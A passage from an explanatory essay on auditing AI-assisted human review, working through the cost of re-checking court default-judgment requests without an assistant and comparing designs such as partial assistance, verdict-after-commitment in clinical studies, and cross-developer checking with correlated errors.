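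The Los Angeles court handles up to 30,000 of these default requests a year. Worledge and colleagues found defects that should have prevented judgment in 4% of the cases they audited. At that rate, the court would receive up to 1,200 defective requests a year. The remaining figures are invented. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the assistant lowers the share of defects reviewers catch from 80% to 70%, so that they miss another 120 a year. To have an 80% chance of detecting this drop, the court would review about 3,900 randomly chosen cases a second time, without the assistant.

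At $15 each, the reviews cost $58,500. If a tenth of them lead to disagreements, and an expert settles each one correctly for $30, arbitration adds $11,700, for a total of about $70,000.

The sample contains about 156 defects. If unaided reviewers alone catch 10% of these when the assistant is harmless and 15% when it is harmful, the audit directly catches about 17 on average. Detecting and fixing a harmful assistant prevents another 19 on average (0.2 × 0.8 × 120). The audit therefore pays for itself if wrongly granting a judgment costs more than about $1,900.

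A better assistant raises that threshold. Suppose the chance of harm is only 2%, and unaided reviewers alone catch 2% of defects if the assistant is harmless and 12% if it isn't. The same audit prevents about five wrong judgments, and each would have to cost more than about $13,000 for the audit to be worthwhile. It could still be justified for cancers or dangerous advice, but not for minor paperwork errors. If nobody can settle the disagreements, the audit finds no faults to correct, so higher stakes don't justify it.

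### Between unaided and fully assisted review

Reviewers can also work with partial assistance, such as the AI's evidence without its verdict, which helped raters in one wave of Jain and colleagues' experiments. Comparing these reviewers with fully assisted ones shows how the verdict affects people's judgement, but not what they miss because the AI selected the wrong evidence, since both groups see the same selection.

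Another option is to show the verdict only after the reviewer has committed to one. This produces an unaided verdict on every item without a second reviewer. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, analysed seven medical studies that worked this way. Clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's and then gave a final answer. Adding up the published counts gives these results:

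| | AI more accurate (4 studies) | Clinicians more accurate (3 studies) |
|---|---|---|
| Kept a correct diagnosis when the AI was wrong | 86% | 69% |
| Switched to the correct diagnosis when the AI was right | 34% | 63% |
| Were right when they stuck to their own diagnosis against the AI | 43% | 71% |

Campagner and colleagues describe a "dominance trap", in which a much stronger AI discourages people from correcting it. The counts from the four studies with a more accurate AI suggest a different problem. Clinicians gave up a correct diagnosis 169 times because of a wrong one from the AI, but kept a wrong diagnosis 1,339 times when the AI was right. Committing to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's may have protected their correct answers but also made them stubborn. The studies can't confirm this because they had no group that saw the AI's diagnosis first. All four also used a simulated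 AI, whose mistakes may not resemble those of a real system.

Reviewers' reluctance to change their answers matters less in an audit, because the useful record is their first verdict. But the quality of that verdict depends on the work they do before giving it. Recchia and colleagues' participants committed to a probability before doing any research, so their first answers show little about what they could have found unaided. Reviewers who know that the AI's answer comes next may also make less effort. If they do a full review first, the organisation loses much of the time the assistant was meant to save, so it may prefer to use this design on a random sample of items.

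A reviewer could instead use an assistant from another developer. This keeps accuracy high, but it gives the least independent check of the three. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) tested how well people and four AI models could detect synthetic legal evidence. The models tended to be right and wrong on the same images, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.84 between models, compared with 0.26 to 0.34 between people and any one model. Vaccaro and colleagues faced the same difficulty in their update, for which AI agents found the studies and extracted the results. They had a model from a different family check a sample of the work, but caution that the two could make similar errors.

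How much an AI's errors overlap with those of its human reviewers probably varies between workplaces. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose that each hospital measure this overlap on its own cases before adopting an AI, and judge the system by the overlap as well as by its accuracy. This requires clinicians to judge some of those cases without the AI.
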